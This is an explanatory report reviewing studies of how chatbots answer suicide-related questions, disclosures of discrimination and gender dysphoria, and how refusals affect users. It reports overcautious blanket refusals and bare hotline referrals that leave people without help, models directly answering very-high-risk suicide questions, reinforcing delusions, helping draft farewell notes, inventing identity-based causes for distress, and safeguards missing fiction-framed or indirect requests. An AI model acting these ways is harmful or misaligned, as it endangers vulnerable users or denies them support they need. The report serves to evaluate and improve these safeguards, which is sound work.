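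Whether a model should refuse everyone who asks a particular question depends on who tends to ask it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 in every 1,000 people who ask are at risk of suicide, and that an answer raises the chance that each of them dies by one percentage point. Answering everyone then causes one extra death per 5,000 questions. Refusing everyone prevents that death but sends 4,900 students, nurses and novelists to look elsewhere, which seems justified. Refusing would be harder to justify for a question such as what to lock away from a suicidal teenager, because leaving a parent without an answer could also lead to a death.

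When someone discloses suicidal thoughts along with a dangerous request, the model has much less need to guess. The share of askers who have suicidal thoughts rises from 20 in 1,000 to nearly everyone, so the case for withholding the information is stronger than when the same question comes on its own. However, this is not a reason to stop talking to the person. If withholding works by gaining time, a reply that ends the conversation leaves them alone for that time.

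### Thirty graded questions

Many questions about suicide fall between clearly harmless and clearly dangerous. McBain and colleagues (2025) tested how chatbots handle the whole range in *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*. They wrote 30 questions about statistics and policy, the process of a suicide attempt, and support for someone with suicidal thoughts. Petrova (2025) describes the method in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. Thirteen clinicians graded each question from 1 to 5 by the risk that someone could use a direct answer to harm themselves, and the team sorted the questions into five risk levels by average grade. The team then sent each question 100 times to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and two researchers coded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered it directly.

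Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, report that none of the chatbots answered very-high-risk questions, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered very-low-risk ones. Below the very-high-risk level, the chatbots hardly distinguished one level from another, since the odds of a direct answer to low-, medium- and high-risk questions did not differ significantly from the odds for very-low-risk ones. Gemini was more cautious but no better at telling levels apart, answering 25% of the very-low-risk questions and 20% of the high-risk ones. ChatGPT erred in both directions, answering 78% of the high-risk questions but often declining to suggest online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. It also gave people an outdated hotline number.

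The researchers ran this test in October 2024, through cloud services for developers, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT answered high risk questions about suicide new study finds*. Two teams have since put the same questions to newer models. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of GPT-5 in *Beyond Simulations*. For *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 30,000 replies in March 2026, half from ordinary apps and half through the interfaces developers use to build their own products. McBain also worked on that study.

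| Models | Direct answers, high-risk questions | Direct answers, very-high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o mini (2024) | 78% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 69% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok-4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Scout, developer interfaces | 80% | 25% |
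| The same five in their makers' apps | 48% | 5% |

Unlike the 2024 models, GPT-5 answered less often at each higher level of risk. GPT-5.1 did not follow this pattern, and it answered one of the very-high-risk questions 81% of the time. The 25% in the table is worrying because the 2024 models never answered very-high-risk questions through the same kind of access. Part of the increase may come from Grok and Llama, which the 2024 test didn't include, or from the scoring. In 2026, a language model coded the replies by checking for any content that substantively answered the question. It matched human coders on 96% of a sample of 300 replies, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain much of the change.

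A direct answer can be harmless. In one of the 30 questions, someone discloses suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, and the right response is to give some. Cantor and colleagues' example of a reply that doesn't answer this question directly is an apology for being unable to help with requests related to self-harm, plus a pointer to resources. One of their examples of a direct answer to a question about access to something dangerous only refers the person to a licensed professional. The coding also puts a curt refusal in the same category as a warm reply that withholds one fact, so it can show whether a model withholds information but little about how the model treats the person.

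The clinicians' grades also need caution. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who rate the safety of mental health chatbots disagree on principle, and that averaging their ratings hides this. If half of a panel grades a question at 1 because an answer could reassure people, and the other half grades it at 5 because an answer could kill someone, the average is 3, even though nobody on the panel thinks the question is moderately dangerous. Some of the chatbots' inconsistency at the middle levels could reflect real disagreement about how they should respond.

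A chatbot can score well on the dangerous questions by answering almost nothing. Stamatis and colleagues also tested Ash, a mental health support chatbot built by a company that employs four of the study's six authors. Ash never answered a high-risk question, but it answered only 5% of the very-low-risk ones. The researchers write that Ash adjusted its directness to risk more appropriately than the GPT-5 models did, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. An emotional support app may not need to discuss statistics, but someone whose innocent question is deflected won't know why.

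### Requests that look neutral

A request can be dangerous without appearing so. Someone writes that they have just lost their job, then asks a factual question that a tourist or a student might ask. Either sentence is unremarkable alone, but together they may mean that the person is looking for a way to die. Moore and colleagues tested chatbots on such messages in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025), which examined whether language models could replace therapists. Some chatbots expressed sympathy about the job and then answered the question in full. More generally, the researchers found that even larger and newer models responded inappropriately to people with serious conditions.

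Safeguards miss such messages because they contain no mention of self-harm for a filter to detect, and the question looks ordinary to a model that has learned to refuse harmful-looking requests. Tests with blunt requests don't reveal this weakness. The GPT-5 models that Stamatis and colleagues tested responded appropriately to nearly 100% of unmistakably unsafe requests, and did about as well when someone pressed for the information over several messages. On a different set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, 12% of GPT-5's replies were harmful, as were 44% of GPT-5.1's and 29% of GPT-5.2's.

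When a disclosure followed by a request is ambiguous, the best response is to ask about suicide before answering. A model could say, "Losing your job like that is a shock. Are you having any thoughts of suicide?" For a real tourist, the question would be awkward only for a moment. Refusing outright would insult the tourist, and a person in danger would learn which words to leave out next time. Someone in danger can still say no and get the answer, but asking gives them a chance to say yes, which neither a refusal nor an immediate answer does.

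People can be far more indirect than this. Stamatis and colleagues describe an Ash user whose private code used shapes and symbols for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colors for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the separate classifier that scans messages for risk didn't flag the message, but the main model interpreted it correctly and offered crisis resources. A keyword list could not have caught that message, which is a good reason to rely on more than a filter.

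### Help with a task

Transluce's August 2026 evaluation also covered requests for help with a task. It included 77 variants of models that eight developers had released since May 2024. Transluce wrote 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult, and automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviors that more than 30 clinical experts helped define. Transluce found almost no instances of newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide, and newer models connected people to human support more often than older ones did.

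Transluce's clearest figures concern psychosis and mania, where a chatbot can do harm by agreeing with a false belief or encouraging a reckless plan. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, the range was 69% to 82%. Transluce could test the oldest models only through developer interfaces, so app users may have had different experiences with them.

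Safeguards worked less well when requests were framed as fiction. Models also sometimes helped with practical preparations for death, such as a farewell note to relatives. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models aren't good at detecting the distress behind such tasks and that "they'll still help with the task".

The reason to decline to write a farewell note is that finishing it completes a step towards an attempt. This is a weaker reason than the one for withholding information about lethal means, because a note contains no dangerous information and writing it might help. Someone writing to their sister, for example, might notice that they don't want to leave her. A model can decline to write the goodbye and ask what the person most wants her to know. That keeps any benefit of the writing, and might lead to a message the person could send her tonight, while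 alive.

Transluce reports that the apps were not generally safer than the developer interfaces, apart from their banners with crisis resources. Cantor and colleagues found far fewer direct answers in the apps, although Gemini's app answered slightly more often than its developer interface. Both results may be right, because Cantor and colleagues sent single questions, many of them explicit, and an app's extra filters may catch those more easily than a long conversation in which the risk builds gradually. Either way, someone who confides in a video game character may have less protection than a ChatGPT user, unless the game's developer has added safeguards.

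### Refusing the request without refusing the person

Suppose the writer who lost a job in March writes again a few weeks later: "My brother found out on Sunday. He hasn't said a word to me since and I can't see a way back from that. Just tell me how to end it."

The bare refusal is "I can't help with that. You can call or text 988." It rightly gives no information about how to die, but it doesn't mention the brother, the silence since Sunday or the writer's shift from hoping not to wake up to asking how to die. Someone reading it could reasonably conclude that the whole message was unacceptable.

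A better reply withholds exactly the same information:

"He found out on Sunday and hasn't said a word since, after you spent months trying to keep it from him. That sounds unbearable. I won't tell you how to end your life, but I want to talk about tonight. Is there something near you that you're thinking of using? If you might act on it, please call 911 now. You can also call or text 988 and tell them what you just told me."

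The limit takes up half a sentence of the reply and is stated precisely, so the writer can tell that they can still talk about suicide here. The reply doesn't mention policies or what the model was designed to do. It accepts that the situation feels unbearable but doesn't agree that there is no way back. It also asks about means within reach, as a crisis counselor would, without suggesting any.

The writer may well ask again. Repeating the refusal in the same words would sound scripted, and giving in on the fourth request would make the first three refusals pointless. A model can keep the limit and move the conversation on by replying, "I'm still not going to tell you that. What happened on Sunday, when he found out?" This is hard for models because safeguards can weaken in long exchanges.

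A model can also withdraw from the person without declining any request, a behavior that Judd and colleagues measured. Stamatis and colleagues warn against judging safety only by whether a reply contains a hotline number, and both replies to the writer would pass such a test.

### When support gives the answer away

Sometimes the dangerous part of a message can't be separated from the rest. Suppose someone describes a plan and asks whether it would work. Replying "No, that wouldn't kill you", even to reassure them, lets them rule out that plan and look for another. Declining can also reveal the answer. If a model reassures people about the weak plans but declines to discuss the lethal ones, someone who asks about several can tell which are lethal from the refusals. The only safe policy is to respond to every plan in the same way, by declining to judge whether it would work and asking how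 close the person is to acting on it.

That policy has to change if the person has already attempted suicide. The model needs to tell them to get emergency care immediately, even if they feel fine. It can give that advice to everyone who reports an attempt, without explaining how dangerous the attempt was. This will send some people to hospital unnecessarily, but that is much better than wrongly telling one person that they can stay at home.

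Safety advice creates a similar problem. A list of things to remove from the house helps a worried mother, but her son could read it as a list of options. If the son asks, the model can avoid giving the list by asking what he has in mind. The mother needs the list itself, and her son could get it by pretending to be her, however the model words its reply. Prevention organizations already publish such advice because they judge that it saves more people than it endangers. A model should therefore probably give it to someone who asks as a parent, unless earlier messages suggest that the user is the person at risk.

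## How models answer disclosures of discrimination and gender dysphoria

Models seldom refuse people because they mention being gay, trans, Black or an immigrant. But some recent models tell such people that their identity explains their distress when they haven't said so. There is less evidence about people who describe discrimination, and most of it concerns social media filters.

### Reports that repeat the abuse

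Suppose a woman writes, "My manager told a customer not to mind me because I'm only the diversity hire. Everyone laughed." She has to repeat the insult to explain what happened. Philosophers of language would say that the manager used the insult and that she only mentions it. A filter that reacts to abusive wording may treat the two alike, especially since people often leave out quotation marks in casual messages.

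*NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens with replies that rebut hateful statements. These replies often repeat some of the original words. The table compares how often four systems flagged the harmless rebuttals and the hateful statements themselves.

| System | Rebuttals flagged as hate speech | Hateful statements flagged as hate speech |
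|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24% | 22% |
| Perspective (toxicity score) | 20% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 80% |

ToxiGen HateBERT, a classifier built to detect hate speech, flagged the rebuttals about as often as the hate speech itself. The language models did much better, but they are now old, and the margins of error on the rebuttals are 5 to 10 percentage points. Many of the mistakes seem to come from confusing the mention of a statement with its use. Across hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the rebuttals in which it had mistaken mention for use, and 4.5% of the rest. Prompts that taught the models the distinction reduced the errors.

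A rebuttal is an easier case than a disclosure in one respect, because its writer argues against the offensive words, while the woman in the example only reports them. Gligorić and colleagues found that errors depended partly on how strong a stance the writer took towards the quoted language, so models might handle a flat account from someone still in shock differently. However, in work with colleagues, Rho (2024) found that language models can distinguish racial microaggressions (everyday slights) from Black users' accounts of suffering them.

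Lee (2023), in *Won't you be my neighbor?*, studied real disclosures on a social network for neighborhoods. Both algorithms and human users censored accounts of racial discrimination more than posts about bad experiences unrelated to race, so the negative tone of the disclosures can't easily explain the difference. When Lee and colleagues published the research in 2024, they reported this pattern for five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models. In an experiment, Black Americans who merely saw such a post suppressed viewed the community and their place in it more negatively.

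Because people flag these posts too, a filter trained on their decisions could learn to do the same. When the researchers reframed the guidelines that users apply, people silenced fewer accounts of racism, whatever their politics. This is an easy change for a platform that relies on its users to report posts, but it doesn't correct a classifier that has already learned the old pattern.

Filters also react to the mention of a group, so quoted insults may be only part of the problem. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) tested five moderation services on text related to nine identity groups. The services wrongly suppressed text about seven of the groups more often than text unrelated to identity. Those seven included both majority and marginalized groups. USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024) reports that moderation algorithms often rated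 posts by non-binary users of X as more toxic, even when the posts contained nothing harmful.

The response may also depend on which filter an app uses. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes found that seven moderation systems rated identical hateful content very differently, and that the differences were larger for some groups than others. They tested hate speech rather than reports of it, but systems that classify an insult differently are also likely to differ on a message that quotes it. The woman with the laughing colleagues could therefore get a reply in one app and an error in another.

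### What chatbots reply to reports of discrimination

Few published tests examine how chatbots reply to reports of discrimination. A filter's error rate shows how often it might wrongly block such a message, but not whether the chatbot accepts the person's account, looks for excuses for a landlord accused of discriminating, or promises a legal victory.

*SDARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognizing and responding to stigma in conversations, comes fairly close to testing how models answer these disclosures. Its labels cover stereotypes, prejudice and discriminatory behavior, and some would fit a bad reply to a disclosure. Two examples are patronising pity, which reduces a person to someone helpless or lesser, and withholding help, which includes discouraging someone from seeking access to something. A rubric that checks only for hostile language would miss a sympathetic reply that treats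 a competent adult as a helpless victim.

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people who had faced discrimination deliberately tried to get a language model to produce biased statements. When they succeeded, participants found the statements hard to dismiss because they took them to reflect what society as a whole thinks, not one person's opinion. Some began to question their own experiences. When the model did not produce biased statements, some took that as a sign that its training data contained supportive views. These participants provoked the model on purpose, so biased replies could affect someone seeking comfort more or less strongly.

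A good test would also need more than one kind of disclosure. Yang, Tagore and Foucault Welles (2025) studied people who describe everyday racism on social media, and point out that the effects of that racism depend on the person's role and the situation. A passenger insulted by a stranger on a bus may want someone to agree that it was humiliating. Another passenger who saw it and said nothing may be ashamed, and replying "I'm sorry that happened to you" would not address his shame.

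Suppose someone writes, "The landlord was friendly on the phone. Then he saw my headscarf and told me the flat had gone. It's still listed tonight." A test could check whether the reply addresses the fact that the flat is still listed, whether it offers another explanation she didn't ask for, and whether it overstates what she could prove. It could also check whether the reply draws conclusions about her whole life from this one incident, a fault that researchers have studied much more closely than the others.

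### One added sentence

In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel and colleagues tested how a single sentence about identity changes a model's reply. They used 654 posts from r/SuicideWatch that express suicidal ideation, 153 from the same community that express distress without mentioning suicide or death, and 500 from the collection for training self-harm detectors. They first removed posts that already mentioned sexual orientation, gender identity, race, religion, disability or immigration status, so any link between one of these and the person's distress had to come from the model.

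Each post appeared in 16 versions. Nine began by stating a marginalized identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant), as in "I'm trans." Four began with a majority identity (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). Two began with "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher", to show the effect of adding any personal fact. The last had no added sentence. Six models answered every version twice, once with a short instruction to be helpful and empathetic and once with a response protocol written with a clinician. GPT-5-nano judged the roughly 250,000 replies.

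The table gives results for the posts with suicidal ideation, as percentages of replies. "Any refusal" again includes deferrals and generic non-engagement. Identity attributions here include replies that only suggest the identity is the cause.

| Model | Any refusal, marginalized | Any refusal, majority | Identity attribution, marginalized | Identity attribution, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 16.5 | 18.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
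| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.9 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 1.3 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 0.5 |

A Black or trans person who discloses suicidal ideation to one of these models is about as likely to get an answer as a White or cisgender person. Refusal depended far more on the model than on the person's identity, and so did recognizing the risk of suicide and offering crisis resources. On these last two measures, the two groups of identities differed by less than two percentage points within each model.

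On the posts from the collection for self-harm detectors, two models were much more likely to invent a cause related to the person's identity when that identity was marginalized. Gemini-3.8-Flash made these identity attributions in 0.3% of replies after majority disclosures and 8.7% after marginalized ones, while Qwen3.5-9B went from 0.2% to 8.9%. These two models made such attributions most often, even though Gemini-3.8-Flash had the lowest response risk of the six models on a broad checklist of faults. The checklist includes questions about bias and stigma, but overall response risk differed little between the two groups of identities, apparently because a kind sentence about someone's supposed struggles isn't counted as stigma.

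One of the posts came from someone who wanted to die, was thinking about self-harm, and denied accusations of seeking attention. When the post began with "I'm cisgender", the model replied that this feeling is common for "people in deep distress", but when it began with "I'm trans", the model attributed the feeling to "people experiencing severe depression and gender dysphoria". The writer had not mentioned gender dysphoria, and many trans people don't have it, or no longer do.

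The invented cause can also replace the real one. Another person was recovering from surgery and worried about the rent and a relationship. When the person said "I'm White", the reply acknowledged their "financial worries". When the person said "I'm an immigrant", the corresponding sentence mentioned "your immigration status" instead of the financial worries. In a third pair of replies, to someone anxious about a husband's reaction, shame about "your emotions" became shame about "your bisexuality".

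Goel and colleagues call this pattern compassionate othering. The term comes from a study of medical students who wrote sympathetically about refugee patients but saw them mainly in terms of the hardship they assumed refugees had suffered. Such a reply can sound more perceptive than a plain one because it seems to address something the person left unsaid. It will be right for some people, but others will have to explain that they are upset about something else, such as the rent.

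### Who gets an explanation and who gets a resource

The models made far more attributions for some identities than for others. The table gives percentages of replies, pooled across the six models. The last column shows how often a reply to a post with suicidal ideation offered a resource for that identity, such as Trans Lifeline.

| Added identity | Attribution, suicidal ideation | Attribution, distress only | Attribution, self-harm collection | Identity-specific resource |
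|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Trans | 3.5 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 19.0 |
| Black | 2.1 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 8.3 |
| Gay | 1.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 18.9 |
| Disabled | 1.4 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Latino | 1.0 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Muslim | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 8.7 |
| Student | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Cisgender | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Immigrants fared worst. Gemini-3.8-Flash attributed their distress to being an immigrant in 14% of replies to the posts with suicidal ideation and 34% of replies to the self-harm collection, yet the models almost never pointed them to help meant for immigrants. When a reply attributes someone's despair to immigration, it would be useful to suggest a legal aid group or a helpline in the person's language. The models rarely attributed Muslims' distress to being Muslim but gave them a fair number of specialized resources, so a model can evidently offer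 such help without explaining the person's distress.

The gap in resources may exist simply because some services are better known. The Trevor Project and Trans Lifeline are national services that appear in many lists of hotlines, and a model trained on such lists will reproduce them. Immigrants and disabled people in the United States have no crisis line as well known.

Attributions were also about three times as common for posts without suicidal content (5.8% after marginalized disclosures, against 1.9% for suicidal posts from the same community). Perhaps replies to suicidal posts focus on the danger and have less room to speculate about causes. If so, the problem could be more common in ordinary conversations about work, sleep or loneliness than in the crises that researchers mostly test. However, the figures for posts without suicidal content come from only 153 posts.

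### Whether the added sentence was a fair test

One objection to this design is that people usually mention things for a reason. Someone who opens a message with "I'm an immigrant" and then describes despair may well mean that the two are connected, and a human listener might guess the same. In the test there was no connection, because the researchers had added the sentence themselves. A model that makes this guess would be right more often in real messages than it was in the test.

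The comparison sentence "I'm a student" also suggests that being a student matters, and studying is a common source of misery, yet the models blamed it in only about 0.5% of replies. They ignored "I'm straight" almost entirely. The models therefore mostly blame an identity when they associate it with hardship. That association has some basis in population statistics, so blaming the identity isn't absurd, but it is still a guess about the individual.

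The size of the effect also depends on the baseline. On the suicidal posts, Gemini-3.8-Flash had an attribution rate of 0.5% after majority identities and 1.7% with no added sentence. Some of these cases must be mistakes by the judge or identities that the model read into the post. Marginalized disclosures raised the rate about ninefold compared with majority identities, but only about threefold compared with the unchanged posts. The contrast is much clearer in the self-harm collection, where the six models together had a rate of 0.0% on unchanged posts.

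One of the researchers checked 25 replies that the judge had flagged for identity attribution and agreed with 24. The same person found no attribution in 25 unflagged replies, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 11%, so the reported rates could easily be too low. If the judge had missed an attribution in even 5% of the unflagged replies, the true rate for marginalized identities on the suicidal posts would be nearly 7%, more than triple the reported 1.9%.

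Each model also gave only one reply to each message, so nobody could correct it. If a person answered "No, it's the rent," the model might apologize and give a better answer, or it might repeat the same theory.

### ChatGPT and questions about depression

A smaller study found much the same in an ordinary chatbot app. In *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions that people had sent to a counseling website about depression, anxiety, self-esteem and breakups. In March 2026 they put three versions of each question to ChatGPT 5.3: the original, one with a statement that the person was straight, and one with a statement that the person was gay, lesbian, bisexual, queer or transgender. They ran each version three times, in new chats, and read all 450 replies themselves.

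ChatGPT refused none of them. For each feature, the table shows how many of the 50 questions got at least one reply, out of three, with that feature.

| Feature of the reply | Original | Straight | LGBTQIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Left the answer incomplete | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mentioned the identity | 1 | 2 | 39 |
| Focused on the identity unnecessarily | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Treated the person unfairly because of it | 0 | 0 | 2 |

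Mentioning the identity isn't a fault in itself, and the practical advice was broadly the same in all three versions. The nine cases of unnecessary focus are closer to the attributions Goel and colleagues counted. A gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, and the reply said that gay men often use humor as a shield against rejection, though he hadn't mentioned rejection. One of the two replies coded as unfair told a man with depression and chronic pain not to isolate himself, "especially as a gay man".

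The researchers counted a question if any of its three replies had the fault. The nine questions they counted, out of 50, therefore represent between 9 and 27 faulty replies out of 150, or 6% to 18%. The lower end is close to the rates for Gemini and Qwen in the larger test, but 18% would be much higher.

Only one question in 50 no longer got practical help. A lesbian mother asked how to help her daughter, who had severe depression and obsessive thoughts. All three replies focused on the mother's own feelings and offered strategies only if she asked for them, whereas the original version of her question got practical advice. A single case shows that the problem can occur but gives little indication of how often.

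The oddest reply went to a woman who had not disclosed her sexual orientation. She asked whether the voices in her head would stop and whether her medication might be causing them, and ChatGPT reassured her about being bisexual. Callihoo and colleagues treat this identity as one the model made up, but it may have carried over from another of their test questions. They used the app's default settings, and ChatGPT's memory feature can bring information from one chat into another, even when the user opens a new window. Either cause would have been alarming for the woman, because the reply didn't address her urgent medical question.

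### Earlier worries about colder replies

Researchers first worried that models would show less warmth to some groups, and only later that they would pay too much attention to identity. *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on posts from mental health communities on Reddit. Most people there don't state their race, so the researchers had GPT-4 guess it from details such as hairstyles. In a sample of 100 posts, its guesses matched a researcher's labels 94% of the time. The researchers then used classifiers to score the empathy in GPT-4's replies.

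GPT-4's replies to people it classified as Black scored 2% to 13% lower on empathy, depending on the prompt, than its replies to people whose race it could not infer. Replies from human Reddit users showed a similar gap of about 11%. Two clinical psychologists who read 50 posts with replies judged GPT-4's replies warmer overall than the Reddit users' replies.

The study's other experiment suggests that race itself did not cause GPT-4's less empathetic replies to Black users. The researchers took 11 posts that gave no clue to the writer's race and added either a plain statement of it or a hint. GPT-4's empathy varied little across these versions. The posts that real Black users wrote may have differed from other posts in subject, style or length, and those differences may have lowered the scores. One sign of a difference is that their posts received about 17 human replies each on average,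 compared with fewer than six for posts by people GPT-4 took to be White. Whatever the reason, these users still got less empathetic replies.

The study also tested prompts meant to close the gap. Telling GPT-4 not to use race, gender or age left significant differences. Only the prompt telling it to use them removed every significant difference, and this result didn't fully carry over to GPT-3.5. With only 47 posts in the White group and 58 in the Asian group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of the simplest fix for identity attribution, which is to tell a model to ignore identity.

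Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ people and 13 others about using chatbots for mental health support. The LGBTQ+ participants valued getting an answer at any hour, particularly if they had nobody to talk to, but found that the chatbots often failed to understand problems specific to their lives. The study predates the models that now bring up identity unasked, so developers may have overcorrected. It is equally possible that models have both faults, since a model can mention the burdens gay men carry without showing any understanding of a particular gay man's trouble with his family.

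### Gender dysphoria itself

A person who discloses gender dysphoria is describing distress, which the statement "I'm trans" does not do on its own. For example, a person might write, "Every time a customer calls me sir I feel sick for the rest of the shift." The person explicitly connects the distress to gender, so a reply that offers general advice about stress at work doesn't address what they said.

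The two tests of added identities don't cover disclosures of gender dysphoria. Goel and colleagues' design required them to first remove posts that mentioned gender identity, which also removed any real accounts of gender dysphoria. Callihoo and colleagues added identities to questions about other subjects. Their results make it fairly likely that current models would answer someone who describes gender dysphoria, and quite likely that the answer would mention an LGBTQ+ helpline, but they don't show whether the answer would be any good.

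Real disclosures could also set off safeguards that "I'm trans" does not, so adding that sentence to a prompt can't test how a model would respond to such disclosures. A 14-year-old who describes distress about a changing body may use words that a filter for sexual content involving minors is built to catch. If someone asks whether hormones would help, a medical question on which specialists disagree, a model could refuse, lecture or express more confidence than the evidence allows. A person who writes about a parent finding out needs a reply that doesn't tell them to go straight to that parent.

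A direct test could pair two messages from trans people, one about feeling sick at being called "sir" and the other about lying awake before an exam. A good model would discuss gender in reply to the first message, but not the second unless the student raises it. The test needs both messages to catch models that always discuss gender as well as those that never do.

### Assuming too much and noticing too little

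Because of that problem, a low attribution rate is a good sign only if the model still takes identity into account when it matters. Nothing in the text of the posts that Goel and colleagues used linked the distress to identity, so a model that ignored every mention of identity would have scored perfectly. Phi-4-mini came close, with almost no attributions, and it also refused most often.

Discrimination is often relevant to a person's distress. *Online racism, online mental health engagement, depression, and suicide risk* notes that young Black, Asian American and Pacific Islander adults have reported depressive symptoms and suicidal ideation in connection with racism online. If someone writes that strangers have sent them racist messages all week, and the chatbot offers a breathing exercise without mentioning the messages, they may reasonably feel that it is avoiding the subject. Professional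 guidance treats both overlooking discrimination and overemphasizing it as departures from the person's own account.

The clinicians' protocol shows how easily fixing one error can cause the other. With it, the pooled rate of identity attribution after marginalized disclosures fell from 1.9% to 0.3% on the suicidal posts and from 3.6% to 0.8% on the self-harm collection. Response risk fell to between 1% and 5%, and nearly every reply offered a crisis resource. But the models also mentioned identity less in general.

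The protocol contains no instructions about identity. For a person in crisis, it calls for a reply of under about 150 words that validates the distress in a sentence or two, gives emergency numbers, encourages contact with someone trusted and asks about safety. It forbids giving general advice or trying to educate the person. A model that follows it has little room to explain anyone's distress, correctly or incorrectly. The drop in attributions therefore doesn't show that the models learned to tell when identity is relevant.

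In a first reply to someone in danger, it may be acceptable to set aside the rent, the surgery or the racist messages and ask whether the person is safe. This is less acceptable once the conversation continues, because the person then needs to talk about the reasons for their distress.

Disability was an exception to the general improvement. With the protocol, the share of replies that attributed distress to disability fell only from 3.4% to 2.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and rose from 1.4% to 1.8% for MedGemma. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* found a related problem in filters, which were more likely to flag harmless text about disability for self-harm or health reasons. A filter may therefore treat a disabled person's mention of their disability as a sign of danger, and a model may then treat the disability as the cause of their distress.

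Nobody has measured whether unfounded attributions or replies that ignore an identity hurt people more. An unfounded attribution can be close to the truth, and a person who notices the mistake can correct it, though someone who is suicidal may not have the energy. When a reply ignores an identity, the person has to bring it up again, and some will conclude that they shouldn't. Both errors probably reduce trust, which makes people more likely to stop writing before they have revealed how much danger they are in.

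A model can avoid most of the trouble by asking whether someone's identity is part of the problem, as clinicians do in the Cultural Formulation Interview. Suppose someone writes, "I'm an immigrant. I've worked double shifts since May and I still can't make the rent." A model could reply, "Double shifts for months and the rent still isn't covered. Is it mainly the money, or is being an immigrant making this harder too?" The model then acknowledges the first sentence without assuming what it means. Being asked this in every conversation would be tiresome, however. One participant in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* found it a particular burden to describe experiences of discrimination repeatedly. If the same person had mentioned being an immigrant only in passing, in the middle of a message about the rent, the model could talk just about the rent.

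## What refusals, referrals and continued talk do to the person

Scoring a chatbot's reply doesn't measure how it affects the person who gets it. Most of the evidence on those effects comes from small surveys and interviews, in which people describe how a refusal or a hotline number felt and what they did next. Their accounts show which effects are possible but are a poor guide to how common they are.

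### How a refusal feels

In August 2025 Tang and colleagues surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 used language models for mental health support and 21 were mental health professionals. Only 13 of the users had met a refusal themselves, so the researchers also asked everyone to judge written scenarios. They based these on the 11 news articles and seven social media posts left after filtering 2,791 search results. People seldom post about refusals that did them no harm, and the researchers acknowledge that their scenarios lean towards bad experiences.

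Participants rated the psychological effect of each refusal from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 meaning neither. On average, professionals rated the refusals roughly neutral (4.07) and users rated them slightly harmful (3.64). Ratings varied so much within each group (standard deviations of 1.70 and 1.92) that a gap this small could easily be due to chance. The two groups also judged different scenarios, because users got ones that matched their own use of chatbots while professionals got a random selection.

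Across both groups, participants expected refusals to do more good in the long term (4.07) than in the short term (3.49). A refusal may well hurt at first and help later, but most participants were guessing how it would affect a stranger.

The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals, and divided the experience of refusal into five phases.

| Phase | What a user described | What a professional said |
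|---|---|---|
| Expectations form | Newspaper articles led him to think of ChatGPT as a friend | People should learn a chatbot's limits early |
| The model refuses | He mentioned that alcohol tires him more as he ages, and the model told him to see a doctor | A clinician would ask what the person was looking for |
| The person reads the wording | A blunt refusal made her feel ashamed | Someone who already feels hopeless may conclude that even the AI doesn't want to help |
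| The model refers the person elsewhere | "See a doctor" felt patronizing | A bare crisis number can feel like the AI hanging up |
| The person deals with the aftermath | She switched from ChatGPT to Gemini | A therapist may be able to repair lost trust, which a chatbot might not |

Some refusals hurt more because the earlier conversation had been warm. The man who thought of ChatGPT as a friend became angry and sad when it stopped talking to him, and said it felt like losing one. Another user knew he was dealing with a machine and still felt betrayed when it wouldn't take his side in an online argument.

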